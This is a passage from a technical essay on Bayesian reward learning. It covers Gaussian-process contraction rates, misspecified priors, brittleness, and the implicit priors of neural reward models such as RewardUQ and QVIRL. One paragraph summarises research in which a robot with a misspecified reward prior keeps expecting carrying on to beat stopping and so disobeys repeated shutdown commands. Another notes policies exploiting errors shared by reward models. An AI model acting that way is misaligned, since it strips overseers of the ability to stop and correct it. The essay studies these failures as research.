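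*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) has a similar result for a related problem, in which the observer infers the objective behind a series of optimal decisions. The result assumes that any two objectives lead to different decisions in situations that occur with positive probability. Reward functions that differ only by shaping or scale violate this assumption, so in IRL the result can apply only to classes of such functions.

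Neither theorem covers a Gaussian process prior with the Boltzmann likelihood, but half of Schwartz's condition is easy to check. If two reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their optimal action values differ by at most

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The log probabilities of any action then differ by at most $2\alpha\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the relative entropy is at most the same amount. With $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is 0.02. A prior that gives positive probability to every such band around a continuous reward function therefore meets the requirement on prior probability. The squared-exponential and Matérn priors on the track meet it. The tests still have to be constructed for the specific problem, and the observations must keep including the relevant states.

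### How fast a Gaussian process learns

A guarantee of eventual learning is worth little if it takes a trillion answers. van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, show that the speed depends on the concentration function

$$\varphi(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h\in\mathbb{H}:\,\|h-R_0\|<\varepsilon}\|h\|_{\mathbb{H}}^2\;-\;\log P\big(\|R\|<\varepsilon\big),$$

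where $\mathbb{H}$ is the RKHS of the kernel. After $n$ observations, the posterior concentrates within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of the truth, where $\varepsilon_n$ satisfies $\varphi(\varepsilon_n)\le n\varepsilon_n^2$.

The function $\varphi(\varepsilon)$ is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of the prior probability of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the truth, $R_0$. Its second term is the same quantity for a ball around zero, which depends only on the kernel. The other term is the increase from moving the ball to $R_0$. It is determined by the smallest RKHS norm of any function within $\varepsilon$ of $R_0$, and it is finite whenever $R_0$ lies in the support of the prior. The right-hand side, $n\varepsilon^2$, is roughly the evidence that $n$ observations provide against a function at distance $\varepsilon$ from $R_0$. The observer can learn $R_0$ to within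 the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which this evidence outweighs $\varphi(\varepsilon)$.

For the Wiener process, the small-ball term grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The condition becomes $1/\varepsilon^2\le n\varepsilon^2$, so this bound on the error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$. A smoother true function doesn't improve this rate, because finitely many noisy answers can't remove the roughness of the prior's draws.

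If the truth has smoothness $b$ (roughly, $b$ derivatives) and depends on $d$ features, the best rate any method can guarantee is $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$. van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, derive the rates for regression, where the observer measures $R$ directly with normal noise. A Matérn prior of smoothness $\nu$ gives $n^{-\min(\nu,b)/(2\nu+d)}$, which matches the best rate only when $\nu=b$. The table applies their formulas to a truth with $b=2$ and $d=1$. The last column ignores constants and starts from 1,000 measurements.

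| Prior | Rate | Measurements needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu=2$ | $n^{-2/5}$ | 5,700 |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16,000 |
| Matérn, $\nu=5$ | $n^{-2/11}$ | 45,000 |
| Squared exponential, fixed length scale | $(\log n)^{-3/4}$ | 36 million |

These are upper bounds on the error, but *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (Castillo, 2008) derives matching lower bounds in various settings. For the squared-exponential kernel, the 2011 paper proves that the error can't shrink faster than some power of $1/\log n$ for a broad class of true functions with finite smoothness.

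The sine waves $f_j$ on the track explain the last row of the table. In a simple regression model, the observer multiplies the measured coefficient of each wave by

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\tau^2/n},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is its prior variance and $\tau^2$ is the noise variance. The data outweigh the prior once $n$ exceeds $\tau^2/\lambda_j$. If $\lambda_j=1/j^2$, the tenth wave takes 100 times as many measurements as the slowest one. For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.2, the variances fall roughly as $e^{-0.02(j\pi)^2}$, and the tenth wave takes about 300 million times as many. This strong filtering is an advantage if the truth is analytic, since the tenth wave is then mostly noise. In that case the same prior learns almost as fast as a model with finitely many parameters.

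With a length scale of 0.05, the factor of 300 million drops to about 3.4, which suggests treating the length scale as unknown. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2009) do this in *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth*. In one dimension, they give the reciprocal of the length scale a Gamma distribution. They prove that the resulting prior achieves the rate $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$ for every $b$, up to a power of $\log n$, so the modeller doesn't need to know $b$. For $b=2$ and $d=1$, the rate is $n^{-2/5}(\log n)^{0.9}$.

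The repair changes what a learned length scale means. For a truth with $b=2$ on the track, a suitable length scale shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, so it halves whenever the data grow 32-fold. If an observer used the estimate to measure something about the person, such as how far her tastes carry over from one situation to another, the result would depend on the size of the questionnaire.

### From regression to answers about preferences

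The 2008 and 2009 papers also cover classification, where each observation is a yes or a no whose probability is a fixed S-shaped function of $R(s)$. The questionnaire above is the case where this function is logistic. The 2009 theorem also covers the normal distribution function, which gives the probit likelihood. These theorems therefore apply directly to reward learning when the questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The 2008 theorem also covers comparisons between two positions, because the difference between two values of a Gaussian process is itself Gaussian, as is the difference between the total rewards of two paths.

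The published theorems cover density estimation, regression and classification. They don't cover choices of action in an MDP, because $Q^*$ contains a maximum over later actions and so isn't Gaussian even when $R$ is. The proofs may still carry over. They require relative entropy and similar quantities to be small when two functions are close everywhere. If two reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their optimal action values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is enough to meet this requirement when there are finitely many actions. This is a reason to expect a theorem for MDPs, but it doesn't prove one.

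The distance in the classification theorems weights each position by how often the observer asks about it, so the theorems give no guarantee about positions that never come up. But because this is a root-mean-square distance, the support of a Wiener process includes the prohibition beyond position 0.6. With the logistic likelihood, the observer therefore does learn the prohibition on average along the track, though a short stretch next to the line can remain wrong. The theorems also don't cover algorithms that choose each question based on earlier answers, as the mini-golf robot did.

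### When the prior excludes the truth

If every candidate is wrong, the posterior usually still concentrates on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, as Robert Berk showed in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, give conditions and convergence rates for this in infinite dimensions. Even then, an observer who wrongly assumes normal noise in a regression can still learn the right function.

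It is less benign if the excluded feature is what the person cares about. Suppose she likes the middle of the track, worth 1, and is indifferent between the far end and the reference outcome. The observer assumes that reward is proportional to position, $R(s)=ws$, and asks about the middle and the end equally often. The value of $w$ with the smallest relative entropy solves

$$0.5\,\big(0.731-p(0.5w)\big)+\big(0.5-p(w)\big)=0,\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

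which gives $w=0.37$. After 10,000 answers, the posterior standard deviation of $w$ is about 0.03. The observer is practically certain that the end is the best place on the track, when it is worth nothing to her.

The limit also depends on which questions the observer asks. If the observer asks about the middle ten times as often as about the end, $w$ converges to 1.42 instead. If the prior's support contained the true reward function, the mix of questions would affect only how fast the observer learns. Here, two observers with the same prior who ask the questions in different proportions become certain of different rewards for the end, even with unlimited answers from the same person.

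*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such errors affect a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. If the person is imperfectly rational, this robot can serve her better than one that follows every order literally. The advantage shrinks when the robot's model has the wrong features, and the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience and looking for signs that the model is wrong.

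Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) applies the problem to shutdown commands. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models a person and a robot who share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command if the command is evidence that stopping is better. Carey constructs cases in which an error in the robot's set of possible reward functions removes this reason. This happens most simply when every reward function with positive prior probability ranks carrying on above stopping. The command can then shift probability among these functions, but the robot will still expect carrying on to be better, however often the person repeats the command.

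### When the model of choice is wrong

Even if the prior includes the true reward function, the posterior can converge to the wrong one if the observer misunderstands how rewards produce choices. Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model $\varepsilon$-robust to an error if the learned reward function is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one despite the error. The distance they use is at most 1, which it reaches when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders.

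The Boltzmann model tolerates any error in the rationality coefficient, which changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. But Skalse and Abate prove that, unless actions have no effect on what happens next, no model that is invariant to shaping is $\varepsilon$-robust to even a small error in the discount factor for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The same holds for an error in the transition probabilities if the model depends only on the average reward over next states. Both results apply to the Boltzmann model, the maximum-entropy model and perfect optimality.

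The train to the coast shows how an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can matter. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.89, the ride is worth $x=-89.5$ and the coast is worth $y=100$. The trip is then worth $-89.5+89=-0.5$ to her, and she usually stays at home. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and watches her on enough mornings concludes that $x+0.9y=-0.5$. This rules out her true rewards, for which $x+0.9y=+0.5$.

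If the rewards for the ride and the coast each had a magnitude of about 1, the same mistake would shift the result by about 0.01. The theorem concerns the worst reward function, and the worst cases here have large rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions or making the definition probabilistic as possible remedies. A prior can partly serve this purpose. If rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, a reward of 100 is practically impossible, so the mistake does little damage on average, although it would still harm a person who really has such values.

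They also show that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small errors in the observed policy, partly because their distance ignores scale. If one option is better than another by 0.001, the Boltzmann model predicts that a person chooses it 50.025% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.001, 49.975%. Misjudging her choice frequency by a twentieth of a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking and counts as the largest possible error, though she would hardly notice the difference. The error is harmless when a machine must choose between those two options, but harmful if the same small difference determines something larger in a new environment.

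### Bayesian brittleness

Convergence theorems describe what happens as data accumulate under a fixed prior. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan instead held the data fixed and examined how much the answer can change as the prior varies. In one example, the modeller estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on $[0,1]$, specifying a joint prior for the first $k$ moments (the averages of $X$, $X^2$, and so on up to $X^k$) and leaving the rest of the prior open. For any $k$ and any number of samples, if the measurements are fine enough, the priors that meet this specification give posterior means ranging from 0 to 1.

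An example with rewards shows how this happens. Suppose a person has answered 50 questions about 50 different positions, and the observer's prior gave this series of answers a probability of $0.6^{50}$, or about $8\times10^{-12}$. A continuous reward function can predict all 50 answers almost perfectly if it is +10 at each position she chose over the reference outcome and −10 at each position where she chose the reference outcome instead. Suppose this function is also 1,000 at one position nobody asked about. Moving one millionth of the prior probability to it changes the prior probability of any event by at most one in a million. But after the 50 answers, the posterior odds in its favour are about $10^{-6}/(8\times10^{-12})$, or more than 100,000 to 1, and a machine with this posterior heads for the position nobody asked about.

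The modified prior depends on knowing her answers beforehand. If she had answered even one of the 50 questions differently, the new function's likelihood would have fallen by a factor of about 20,000. The example therefore doesn't show that a prior chosen before the questionnaire is likely to fail in this way, only that a modeller who can justify a prior only to within a millionth of its probability can't derive a guarantee from that alone.

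Another reply is that the result depends on what counts as a small change. If closeness means that the ratio of the two prior densities stays between $1/1.1$ and 1.1 everywhere, the posterior odds between any two sets of reward functions can change by a factor of at most 1.21, whatever the data. This standard excludes the modified prior, which gives positive probability to a single function that had none. That change can be disastrous even though the probabilities differ only slightly. But the standard is too strict for infinite dimensions, where it also excludes trivial changes. The Gaussian priors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 have no density ratio, yet they lead to nearly the same decisions after any ordinary questionnaire.

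### Checking sensitivity in practice

Comparing the decisions that different priors lead to therefore makes more sense than measuring the distance between the priors. A modeller can fit the same data with several priors that seem equally defensible, varying the kernel, the prior mean, the list of features and the assumed discount factor. For each posterior, the modeller finds the best option and computes how much that option would lose under the other posteriors. The options should include those the machine will face later, since priors that give similar predictions in familiar situations can give different ones in new situations. For example, after the single comparison of positions 0 and 2, a length scale of 1 sent the machine to −0.2, while a length scale of 4 sent it to −3.0.

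Repeating the comparison as the data grow helps identify the cause of a disagreement. If the disagreement shrinks, the data are correcting the priors, and the rate indicates how many more answers the modeller needs. If the posteriors disagree and stay as wide as before, the questions give no information about the disputed reward, and more answers of the same kind won't help. If the posteriors are narrow but contradict each other, at least one model excludes the truth.

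A modeller can also check the fitted model by comparing its predictions with the observed choices. In the example with reward proportional to position, the model predicts that the person chooses the middle 55% of the time, but she does so 73% of the time. With 5,000 answers about the middle, the gap is about 26 standard errors, so the modeller should notice it. However, this check detects an error only if the error affects observed choices. If all the priors leave out a feature that never varies in the data, such as the distance to the police in the earlier highway example, the fitted models will agree with one another, predict every choice well, and share the same mistake.

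## The priors implied by neural-network reward models

All the priors so far depend on features, a kernel or a programming language that someone chose. A neural network can learn its own features from data, and reward models for language models are now nearly always networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs fit the data. People who train reward models rarely write down a prior, but the architecture, starting weights and training procedure still make some reward functions more likely than others. In simple cases we can calculate the prior they imply.

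### From weights to functions

Let $r_\theta$ be the reward function that a network computes with weights $\theta$. A probability distribution over $\theta$ makes $r_\theta$ a random function, and the prior probability of a set $B$ of reward functions is the probability of all the weights that produce a member of $B$:

$$P(B)=P\big(\{\theta: r_\theta\in B\}\big).$$

Different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. It is therefore hard to tell which functions a distribution over weights favours.

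The calculation is easy when only the last layer is uncertain. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(x)$, called its embedding, and a linear head returns the reward $r(x)=\theta\cdot\phi(x)$. Suppose the embedding is fixed and the head's weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and precision $a$, which means variance $1/a$. For any finite list of inputs, the rewards are linear combinations of the same normal variables, so they are jointly normal with mean zero. The covariance of two of them is

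$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,r(x')]=\phi(x)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]\,\phi(x')=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{a}.$$

The prior is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')/a$.

Every draw from this process is a weighted sum of the embedding's $d$ coordinates, so the set of all other reward functions has prior probability zero, as with Ng and Russell's chosen features. With a language model, two answers with the same embedding always get the same reward. If the embedding doesn't distinguish true claims from plausible false ones, training only the head on feedback can't make the true claims get higher rewards.

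Answers with similar embeddings are also hard to separate by reward. Suppose two embeddings have length 1 and an inner product of 0.99. The difference between their rewards then has a prior standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02/a}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a person prefers one answer 90% of the time, its reward is 2.20 higher than the other's. That difference is 15.5 standard deviations from zero if $a=1$, but only 1.55 if $a=0.01$. The precision $a$, which many programmers treat as a technical setting, determines whether such a preference is practically impossible or fairly ordinary under the prior.

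### Very wide networks

When the earlier layers are also random, the prior is simple only in a limit. Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units on the track,

$$r(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,h(u_js+c_j),$$

where $h$ is a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, and all the weights are independent. Give each $v_j$ mean zero and variance $\omega^2/H$. The reward at each position is then a sum of many small independent terms. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s, and in a 1996 book, that by the central limit theorem the rewards at any finite list of positions become jointly normal as $H$ grows. The limit is a Gaussian process with kernel $\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(us+c)\,h(ut+c)]$. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the result to networks with many hidden layers in 2018.

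Choosing an activation function therefore has the same effect as choosing a kernel. The rectified linear unit, a popular activation function, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $u$ and $c$ are standard normal, the resulting kernel's first non-smooth term at a short distance is proportional to the distance cubed, as with the Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$. Draws from the limit therefore have only one continuous derivative, although every finite network of this kind consists of straight segments joined at kinks.

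This limit describes most trained reward models poorly. Its kernel is fixed before training, so the data can't change which situations count as similar, and learning such similarities is the main reason to use a network. Training by gradient descent also returns a single function instead of a posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that even a large ensemble of very wide networks, each trained from different random weights, does not in general have the distribution of the Bayesian posterior. The limit also assumes random starting weights, while reward models for language start from weights pretrained on a large amount of text.

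### Pretraining as an unstated prior

To build a reward model for language, developers usually take a model trained to predict text and replace its output layer with a linear head. They then train it with the Bradley-Terry likelihood on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the preferred answer. If they train only the head, the kernel above is exact, and pretraining determines it. Answers that the language model represents similarly then get similar rewards, even if people value them differently.

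Training the other layers too lets the embedding change, but it still starts from the pretrained one. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. They suspected that the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later compared ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, but their members still shared some errors, which policies trained on the ensembles learned to exploit. Separate pretraining runs on similar text with the same architecture evidently vary only part of the prior.

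Earlier Bayesian reward models were often meant for best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. This tends to pick answers whose reward the reward model overestimates. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by approximating a posterior over a small set of added weights and penalising answers with uncertain rewards. The penalty can't help when all the probable reward functions share an error.

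### Laplace approximations for the last layer

The same kind of approximation can choose which questions to ask. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the Laplace approximation to the head of a reward model, which has about 512 weights. The covariance of this normal approximation is the inverse of the matrix

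$$H=aI+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the observed preference. Each comparison reduces uncertainty only along $\delta_i$. Any part of the embedding that depends on the prompt alone cancels in $\delta_i$, so the posterior keeps the full prior variance there however many comparisons people make.

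Their method draws a reward function from this posterior, takes the answer it ranks highest, and pairs it with another answer that is either also strong or has a very uncertain chance of beating it. They tested the method on a language model with 70 million weights, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. After 1,400 comparisons, averaged over three runs, the best setting correctly predicted 59.7% of preferences on unseen prompts, compared with 56.1% for training on randomly chosen pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, the accuracies were 63.5% and 54.9%, but each came from a single run. Random pairs gave lower accuracy with more data, which suggests that differences between runs are not small.

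In these tests, Cercola and colleagues compare ways of choosing questions under one prior and do not vary its precision. The prior on functions still shifts during the experiment, because they also train the last two layers and update the model every 200 comparisons. Each update changes the embedding and therefore the kernel, but the Laplace approximation treats the current embedding as if it had been fixed from the start.

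Another test does compare two priors, on the task of finding the minimum of a standard mathematical function from comparisons. In two dimensions, the neural network's final error was on average 44% lower than that of a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel. But the Gaussian process was so slow that it completed only about 850 comparisons in the ten hours allowed, so the result reflects computing speed as well as the prior.

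### *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

- a Laplace approximation for a linear head;
- an ensemble of 20 small networks on a fixed embedding;
- an ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to every layer;
- repeated predictions with randomly chosen parts of the embedding switched off.

The experiments use three comparison datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and test the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Because accuracy ignores uncertainty, the main score rises when a model is confident and right and falls when it is confident and wrong.

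The linear head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. Model size and the starting model mattered most. The experiments started either from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, or from versions of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods with fixed embeddings did much better with the preference-trained versions. With the general models, they did worse than the methods that adjust the whole model.

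For a linear head on a fixed embedding, changing the starting model changes the kernel. *RewardUQ* calls this initialisation, but in Bayesian terms its experiment varies the prior, and the choice of prior mattered more than the method used to approximate the posterior. The better prior came from a model already trained on over 400 times as many comparisons as the smallest training set contained. It resembles the prior that Chajewska and Koller estimated from other people's utility functions and, like that prior, is less suitable for a new person with unusual values.

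The study also varies $\lambda$, the prior precision of the head's weights, but only to find the value that scores best. As printed, its formulas use two different priors. The most probable weights minimise the average loss over $n$ comparisons plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, so the prior precision is $n\lambda$. The uncertainty is calculated from a matrix that adds $\lambda I$ to a sum over comparisons, so the prior precision there is $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 62,000 comparisons, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.04 in the first calculation and 10 in the second.

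The study also omits the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ from $H$ to save computation. These factors are at most $1/4$, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should in reducing uncertainty. The linear head's intervals therefore do not match those of an exact posterior under any single prior, even when they are well calibrated on the benchmark.

The ensembles have an implicit prior too. In *RewardUQ*, an optional penalty keeps each small network's weights close to their random starting values, which then act roughly like a draw from a prior. For some base models, setting this penalty to zero scored best.

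### A prior on each comparison

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on $z$, the probability that a person would prefer the first of two answers. Their model takes a few example comparisons as input and, for each new pair of answers, returns a Beta distribution over $z$ based on the standard the examples suggest.

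A uniform prior on $z$ for every pair does not determine a prior over reward functions. If each answer's reward were an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, every $z$ would be uniform, because the difference between two such rewards has a standard logistic distribution. But the method does not require the rewards to be independent. How much a judgement about one pair affects predictions about another depends on the network and its pretraining, as it would without the Beta prior.

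The training method is variational inference, which picks a distribution from a convenient family by trading off fit to the data against relative entropy from the prior. Hong and colleagues multiply the relative entropy by $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. They prove that, for one pair taken alone, the best output after the first answer wins is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+N/\lambda$ and 1. Bayes' rule gives parameters 2 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $N=16$, the label instead counts as 160 observations, and the mean is 0.994.

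To test the effect of the relative entropy term, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels of some examples and compared the share of reversed examples with the share of new judgements that followed the reversal. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.25 without the term, 0.14 with a constant weight and 0.10 with a weight that falls as $N$ grows. The prior's strength therefore affected the results, although its shape was always uniform. On RM-Bench, another test for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2%, so the method's main advantage is that users can change the standard without retraining.

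Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, replace the space of reward functions with a small ensemble of trained networks and give each the same prior probability. Each network predicts the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. The method gives more weight to networks that predict held-out results well. To favour lower predictions, it then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the network's prediction and $\beta$ is a constant. They interpret this factor as a likelihood, but it doesn't depend on any observation, so it works more like a pessimistic prior. If the networks predict 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, no choice of weights can bring the weighted average below 0.6, even if the true chance is 0.3.

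### Deep Gaussian processes and learned rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning with networks raises the same questions and adds a planning problem. In 2015, Jin, Damianou and colleagues extended GPIRL by stacking Gaussian processes. One process maps the features of a state to a few hidden quantities, and another maps these to the reward.

Stacking layers changes the prior even if each layer uses a squared-exponential kernel. With one feature, one hidden quantity and all variances and length scales equal to 1, the slope of the reward is the product of two independent standard normal variables. Its absolute value is below 0.1 with probability 0.22 and above 3 with probability 0.020, compared with 0.08 and 0.003 for a single layer. The two-layer prior therefore favours flat stretches separated by steep drops, which GPIRL could produce only by passing the features through an S-shaped curve.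 Jin and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on objectworlds, highway driving and a new grid task in which the reward depends on combinations of neighbouring colours.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) used variational inference to handle larger problems, including some based on medical records. One network returns a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and another returns a single estimate of the optimal action values. A penalty of adjustable strength keeps the two consistent with the Bellman equation. Since each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function, a strong penalty pushes the reward distribution towards a single point.

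Bajgar and colleagues measured this effect on a three-by-three grid, where a sampler showed that most posterior standard deviations should be between 40 and 64. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the method gave standard deviations below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. With 0.1, the posterior was almost the same as the prior. Bajgar and colleagues developed a rival method, but they adapted the older one to use the known transition probabilities and gave it the best penalty they found in their larger tests.

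### QVIRL and its calibration

The rival method, QVIRL, also keeps a distribution over the action values. A network maps each state and action to a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, and a squared-exponential kernel on the embeddings gives the correlations between action values. The Bellman equation then gives a distribution over rewards. The equation contains the maximum of several normal variables, which isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable of approximately the same mean and variance. QVIRL uses the learned embeddings only in the approximate posterior. Its prior is a separate normal distribution or Gaussian process on the rewards.

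The main calibration test used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. ValueWalk, the sampler from Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper, served as the reference. The last column below gives the calculated score for an observer who uses only the prior.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | Chan and van der Schaar | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 | – |
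| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 | −2.52 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% | – |

QVIRL approximates the posterior far better than the older method. But Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same distribution they used as the prior, a normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so an observer who ignored the demonstrations would also have well-calibrated reward intervals. Even the reference sampler improved the log density by only about 0.09 per state, because 25 choices reveal little about 64 rewards. The test shows that QVIRL computes roughly the right posterior when the prior is correct, but not how well calibrated it would be under a wrong prior.

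The policies are clearer evidence that the method learned from the demonstrations. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, policies based on the posterior mean scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for the older method. When the methods were used to choose where to request new demonstrations, QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while the older method stopped improving after ten requests.

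QVIRL also learned from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had been shown to do. With 20 demonstrations, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. A strong imitation method without a reward posterior scored 20.0 and 740. No sampler could check the reward posterior in these games.

Bajgar and colleagues still had to choose a kernel when learning rewards from pixels. For Pong, they gave 45% of the prior's weight to similarity between small image patches, 45% to similarity in how the patches change between frames, and the rest to overall layout and raw brightness. They used different weights for Space Invaders. In both games, they kept the kernel fixed during training and set the prior's standard deviation to match the approximate size of the rewards.

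### Comparing with the prior only at sampled states

On a grid, QVIRL computes the relative entropy between its reward distribution and the prior over all states and actions. A continuous space has too many states and actions to do this, so QVIRL uses only those in each small batch of training data. The data come from the expert and, if available, from an auxiliary source such as the learner's own attempts. Bajgar and colleagues note that training shapes the posterior only where there are data, and recommend using an auxiliary source.

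An exact Gaussian-process posterior returns to the prior far from any data, but QVIRL's loss does not pull the network's output toward the prior at states missing from the batches. The mean and standard deviation the network returns there depend on how it extrapolates, and the standard deviation may be unjustifiably small.

The learner's attempts should correct some of these errors. If the network overestimates the reward in an unfamiliar region, the learner will tend to go there, so the region will appear in later batches and the loss will pull the estimate back towards the prior. If the network underestimates the reward, the learner stays away and the error can persist. The learner's attempts also don't correct errors about states that first become reachable after training, such as the train's new route to the quarry.

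In the lunar landing and highway tasks, the same training also adjusts the prior's length scales and standard deviation. It can therefore lower the relative entropy by moving the posterior towards the prior or the prior towards the posterior. As with GPIRL, the data can't determine the length scale of a feature that never varies.

### Stating the prior on functions

QVIRL is one of several methods that state a prior directly on functions and use a network only to approximate the posterior. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks by comparing their outputs with a chosen random process at sampled inputs, and tested the method on regression and simple decision problems. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2022) kept a prior on the weights but adjusted it until the network's random functions resembled draws from a chosen Gaussian process, and tested this on regression and image classification.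 QVIRL's tests were in reward learning, and all used simulated experts that follow the Boltzmann model.

The comparison with the prior has a difficulty that a finite batch hides. Take the earlier pair of Gaussian priors that differ only in their standard deviations, 10 and 11. At $n$ distinct points with an invertible covariance matrix, the relative entropy of the first from the second is

$$\frac n2\left(\frac{100}{121}-1-\ln\frac{100}{121}\right)\approx0.0085\,n.$$

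The relative entropy is 0.85 for 100 points and 8.5 for 1,000, and it grows without limit as points are added. Burt, Ober and colleagues showed in 2020 that the relative entropy is also infinite for a wide class of distributions defined by networks when the prior is a Gaussian process whose draws don't all lie in a finite-dimensional space. It therefore can't be used to choose between those distributions.

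QVIRL avoids infinite values by dividing the relative entropy by the number of points in the batch and multiplying the result by a constant. On a grid, Bayes' rule determines the prior's weight relative to the demonstrations, but in a continuous space the modeller has to choose it by setting this constant.
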